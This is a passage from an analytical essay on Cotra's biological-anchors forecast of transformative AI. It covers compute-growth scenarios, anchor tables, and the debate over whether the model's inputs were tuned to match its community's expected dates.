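Growth of 10.7 times a year can't continue indefinitely. Crox expected companies to struggle to maintain that rate after about 2030, when the next training runs would require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought energy supply might begin to limit training runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP. If physical computation grows 3.6 times a year from GPT-3's level, it would reach that amount in 2030.

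If growth in computation slows, algorithmic progress might slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computation. The paper notes that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an AI that keeps accelerating its own research without more hardware.

In the table's scenario, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2030 and by Cotra's factor of 2.4 a year afterwards. The table keeps her requirements and changes only the growth rate.

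| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date with Cotra's inputs | Date with faster growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | about 2035 | about 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | about 2045 | about 2032 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | about 2060 | about 2041 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | about 2070 | about 2050 |

With her original weights, half the probability lies at or below roughly the medium-horizon requirement, so the median moves to the early 2030s. This rough estimate agrees fairly well with the late 2034 date Crox got by changing only the growth rates. Her equations and anchors can therefore produce a date close to current forecasts, as Alexander argued. This doesn't show that the anchors are right, because growth this fast would bring almost any requirement in her range within reach by 2050.

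Alexander also concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because METR has recently found that AI can complete tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to give the model useful feedback during training. If a model trained mainly on short tasks learns to complete long ones, slow feedback was less necessary than she feared. METR's results may therefore support the short-horizon anchor.

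### Is 2050 known to be wrong?

Cotra forecast too low a growth rate for the early 2020s. That doesn't show her date was too late, since researchers don't agree that AGI has arrived and economic growth is far below her threshold for TAI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines than before. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, was already mid 2028. The project's original model still counts effective compute, but estimates how much is needed by extrapolating METR's time horizons instead of measuring brains.

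An automated coder is a much narrower achievement than TAI, so forecasting an automated coder in 2028 doesn't by itself refute a forecast of TAI in 2050. The gap between them depends on how quickly automated research leads to everything else, and in 2022 Cotra came to believe this would happen quickly. Davidson also expected AI to improve fast at that stage, but he thought the economy would take longer to adopt it. He guessed that even if the AI reliably did what people wanted, its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. If so, an AGI built in the mid-2030s might not transform the economy until the 2040s.

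According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasts beyond the 2040s now come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. The measured growth in computation doesn't refute them, because Cotra's equations give an early date only if more computation keeps producing more capable AI. Her median looks late, but it could still be right.

The next ten years will be only a weak test of Cotra's original forecast. In 2020 she gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and in 2022 she raised that to 35%. If TAI arrives by then, that will favour the 2022 forecast over the 2020 one by about 2.3 to 1, and if it doesn't, that will favour the 2020 forecast by about 1.3 to 1.

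## Did the framework encode its community's expectations?

Kokotajlo changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. Cotra had got 2050 from the same equations. He recalled this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion Yudkowsky opened on 20 December 2025. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't just admit that "the intuition comes first" and that he then looked for inputs to match it. If Yudkowsky is right, the model is flexible enough that people who already expect AI soon can choose inputs that produce the date they expect.

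Yudkowsky had made the opposite charge against Cotra four years earlier. When the OpenPhil character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mentions its allowance for algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model match the thirty years in Platt's law so exactly. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had chosen, knowingly or not, a date that sounded respectable.

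Both charges depend on the inputs being loosely constrained, but they differ on which way people pushed them. Guessing at motives doesn't help much, because critics can find a motive for any date. Astral Codex Ten lists two complaints that forecasters often hear, that they predict AGI early because they want to live forever and that they predict it so late that nobody can check.

### How much freedom Cotra had

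Cotra had to choose more than twenty inputs. Besides the weights and the trends in prices and spending, she set a rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor and a limit on how much that progress could ever reduce the anchor's compute requirement. A participant in the LessWrong thread copied these settings from her report.

| Anchor | Years for the requirement to halve | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
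|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 3 | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 2 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 2 | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 2 | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ |

If the medium-horizon requirement halves every two years, it reaches its lower limit of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2040. On Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending, no project can afford that much until about 2044. In this rough calculation, faster algorithmic progress would lower the requirement to its limit sooner, but no project could afford it any earlier.

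Alexander writes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. That is true only if the correction also raises Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would reach the thousandfold reduction she allowed in a little over six years.

### Nostalgebraist and Moore's law

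According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that, despite all these inputs, Cotra's model essentially just assumes that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. Moore's law here means the steady fall in the price of computation. If that continues, somebody will eventually be able to afford even an absurd route to AI, such as simulating the whole evolution of animals.

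Alexander says he never entirely understood this objection. The forecast assumes that prices keep falling, just as it assumes that no meteor hits the Earth. Cotra still has to work out when transformative AI arrives given those assumptions, and Alexander thinks her model does this usefully.

The forecast depends more on prices than the comparison with a meteor suggests. If the price of computation had stopped falling in 2020 and Cotra's other assumptions held, one per cent of US GDP in 2100, about $2.2 trillion, would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Of the medians in the table's last column, that would be enough to afford only the lifetime anchor's, and the short-horizon one would be slightly too expensive. So nostalgebraist is largely right about Cotra's claim that TAI will probably arrive this century.

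However, Alexander is right about the date. Even if prices fall as Cotra assumed, her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors give dates about 25 years apart, so Moore's law doesn't determine which is right. The assumption also isn't limited to people who worry about AI, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away can still expect computers to get cheaper.

Alexander accepts nostalgebraist's more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that Cotra had barely researched another input, algorithmic progress. He didn't blame her for admitting this, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. This looks more like neglect than tuning, since someone adjusting a model to reach a chosen date would probably take more interest in an input that affects the forecast so much.

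### A respectable date

A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the commenter argued, she would have changed some other input to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not to deceit. Her 2022 update also seemed suspicious because it moved the same way as opinion around her, and she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events.

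Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into it. He said Cotra had little freedom because she used the only study of its kind, and that her date would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the study's rate up instead of down. The commenter answered that several other changes in her update had shortened her timelines, so in 2020 a reasonable version of the model could already have given an earlier date.

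The commenter is right that Cotra had this freedom. The limits in the table are another example, because Hernandez and Brown measured how fast methods had improved and couldn't have measured where the improvement would stop. But she may not have used that freedom to tune the model.

Cotra's spending forecast is good evidence that she wasn't simply trying to sound respectable. A participant in the thread compared her forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 with what superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted two years after her report. They expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's spending ceiling for 2050 is about 1,700 times their forecast. On her assumptions, falling prices would take 27 years to make up that difference, so she could have made her timeline decades longer by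 using a spending figure that experienced forecasters found sensible.

Most of her other judgement calls do push the forecast for TAI later. She raised the lifetime anchor by three orders of magnitude, assumed slower algorithmic progress and limited its total effect. A bias towards respectable dates would produce this pattern, but so would an honest belief that TAI is much harder than the narrow tasks researchers had measured.

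### What people remember about Open Philanthropy

In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky extends his account from Cotra to Open Philanthropy. He says it settled on opinions by balancing how the people its staff cared about would react. He thinks the staff were earnest but didn't realise how hard it is to stop "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing their beliefs. He also thinks the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made early dates for transformative AI respectable, so he wanted evidence from before then that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or publicity. Evidence that Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissent wouldn't be enough for him.

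He had also accused Oxford's effective altruists, and two of them contradicted him in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the thread. The philosopher Toby Ord reported an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight people, mostly well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each drew a curve of their beliefs about AGI without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that many people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than the date forecast in Cotra's report.

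These recollections count against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford. They also count against the idea that Cotra's model reproduced her circle's beliefs, because her date was later than many of theirs. But they fit his suspicion about respectability fairly well, since it predicts a published date later than the private ones.

Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by a couple of people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that talking openly would persuade others that it was important to get involved in AI, but not that AI was dangerous. So some people did keep early dates private, but their reason had little to do with looking respectable.

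Rohin Shah partly agreed with Yudkowsky about Open Philanthropy. He thought it fair to say that in 2020 the organisation had a median AI timeline of about 30 years and saw a roughly 10% chance that AI would ruin everything. He disagreed that it had set out to promote those beliefs, or that they had much effect on its grants for technical research. He said people usually want to prepare for early AI anyway, because they have more influence over what happens in that case. When he worked at a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, he once asked an Open Philanthropy employee what they believed about some question, and they refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to adapt to their views.

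Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at AI that would arrive sooner and be more dangerous than those two numbers suggest. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said a more than 10% chance of AGI within twenty years mattered to how highly he ranked the cause.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance that it will go down within the week, just as others start moving towards the lifeboats. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had held a contest for critiques of its views and given all the prize money to people who argued for later dates and lower risk. Someone replied that the organisation had inherited the contest from another funder and hadn't seemed excited by the winning entries.

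The timing of Davidson's report is harder to explain by supposing that Open Philanthropy waited for early dates to become respectable. The organisation published it about two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who worked on the model said that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release, and that a spreadsheet with its basic argument existed by December 2021. Shah added that a large and dysfunctional organisation could hardly have changed its strategy and prepared such a report in two months.

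Karnofsky now puts the chance of AGI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepts that the dates he gave before might count as bad if people could have foreseen the change. He said he knew of very few people who had contradicted him with comparably specific forecasts that now look more accurate, though he said Kokotajlo had been more correct in one of their exchanges. He also thought Yudkowsky was judging decisions by predictions. Between 2016 and 2022, Karnofsky had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

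Most of this evidence is what people remembered, years later and after opinion had shifted, about their own conduct or their colleagues'. It still makes it hard to believe that long timelines determined the organisation's grants. Whether those timelines influenced Cotra's inputs is a separate question that nobody in the thread could settle.

### Whose opinions count as evidence?

Yudkowsky's dialogue also attacks treating other people's dates as a neutral default. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Humbali tells him in 1988 that the less he trusts his own model, the more he should centre his forecast on Moravec's 2010. By the end of the dialogue, the same advice means moving his forecast towards about 2050, the date his peers at Open Philanthropy give. Yudkowsky rejects the 1988 version because he doesn't accept Moravec's figure as a base rate.

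Someone who follows Humbali's advice also has to decide which group to defer to. Deferring to the people in Ord's exercise would have given a doubtful forecaster a date of 2034, while deferring to Cotra would have given 2050. No wider authority could settle the choice, and Karnofsky acknowledges this in *AI Timelines* when he asks why there is no robust expert consensus.

Agreement within a circle is also weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as

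n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, eight forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of forecasters is worth more than two. Ord's participants couldn't copy one another's curves, which helps, but colleagues who have discussed AI for years can easily share a mistake.

Shah thought that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, mostly because of its reputation for good thinking and less because of its money. He thought rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If so, people who expect AI early because Yudkowsky does add little evidence beyond his own opinion, and the same is true of people who say 2050 because Cotra did.

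### What the critics' dissent shows

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky complained that the date from Cotra's model was too late, so the simplest version of the first charge, that the model merely returned the shortest expectations in her community, is wrong. The model also changed some people's views. Karnofsky says that it made his dates later. Kokotajlo told Yudkowsky that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, although he conceded that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that his own intuitions still play a central role.

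People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive around 2030 or 2050 can both believe that it is feasible and will probably arrive this century, and an argument between them does little to test that belief. This belief could have entered Cotra's model unnoticed through the 10% weight she gave to requirements beyond the evolution anchor. In her model, such requirements rule out TAI this century. If she had raised that weight to 50% and reduced the others in proportion, the chance of TAI by 2100 would have fallen from almost 80% to about 44%.

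No measurement determines which weight a forecaster should use. Hobbhahn changed the weight on every anchor, but in all three of his versions the weights add up to 90%, which leaves Cotra's 10% unchanged. He may have thought it was right, or he may not have thought to question it. Either way, critics who wanted earlier dates had little reason to challenge an assumption that both sides found plausible.

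A community's expectations can also push a forecast's date later. If its members worry about sounding extreme, or apply a burden of proof as Karnofsky did, they may publish a later date than they otherwise would. Cotra's forecast could therefore reflect what people around her thought even though its date was later than the critics' dates.

The critics don't offer an independent standard either, because Yudkowsky's dates rest on intuitions he hasn't set out. One participant in the thread tried to infer them from his even-odds bet on 2030 and a tweet from December 2022. The tweet guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long", but added that parents conceiving then might have a fair chance of seeing their child live to kindergarten. The participant read this as a median of 2028, while noting that both predictions were partly jokes. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than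 saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had called Cotra's date too late only because people insisted that he say whether it was too early or too late. The participant thought Yudkowsky had still implied a forecast, by pushing back much harder against 2050 than against very early dates.

Matthew Barnett also pointed out that Cotra had forecast transformative AI by her own demanding definition. He still considered 2050 reasonable for that and put his own median at about 2045. Unlike some of those who suspect the framework was tuned, he doesn't assume the date was badly wrong.

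### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of Cotra's inputs, showing which she chose before she saw the result and what she changed afterwards. If she had been aiming for 2050, her changes would tend to move the forecast closer to that year, whether it had come out earlier or later. If she had been trying to reproduce an early date she already believed in, her changes would mostly make the forecast earlier. If she had judged each input on its merits, the direction of a change wouldn't depend on the previous result.

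Future forecasters could make such a record without publishing their views immediately. After hearing about the secret talk of 2018, one participant in the thread wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't yet reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once the author releases the text, anyone can check that it matches. A team could also have different people estimate each input separately, and combine the answers only when all were fixed.

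Cotra's 2022 update is a weaker test. If she had been trying to keep her forecast at a respectable date, she would probably have offset any change that made TAI look nearer. But the update moved her median ten years closer, and it came out before ChatGPT changed which dates people found respectable. That is evidence against a fixed target of 2050, though opinion in her own circle may already have shifted.

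Hobbhahn came closest to choosing inputs blind, since he says he listed his disagreements before checking which way they moved the date. But he had already read Cotra's report and had two more years of data, so the gap between his best guess of 2036 and her date could reflect new evidence as much as any bias in her forecast. If several people had done the same exercise in 2020 without seeing her result, the suspicion of tuning would be hard to sustain if most had landed near 2050 and hard to dismiss if most had landed near 2035.
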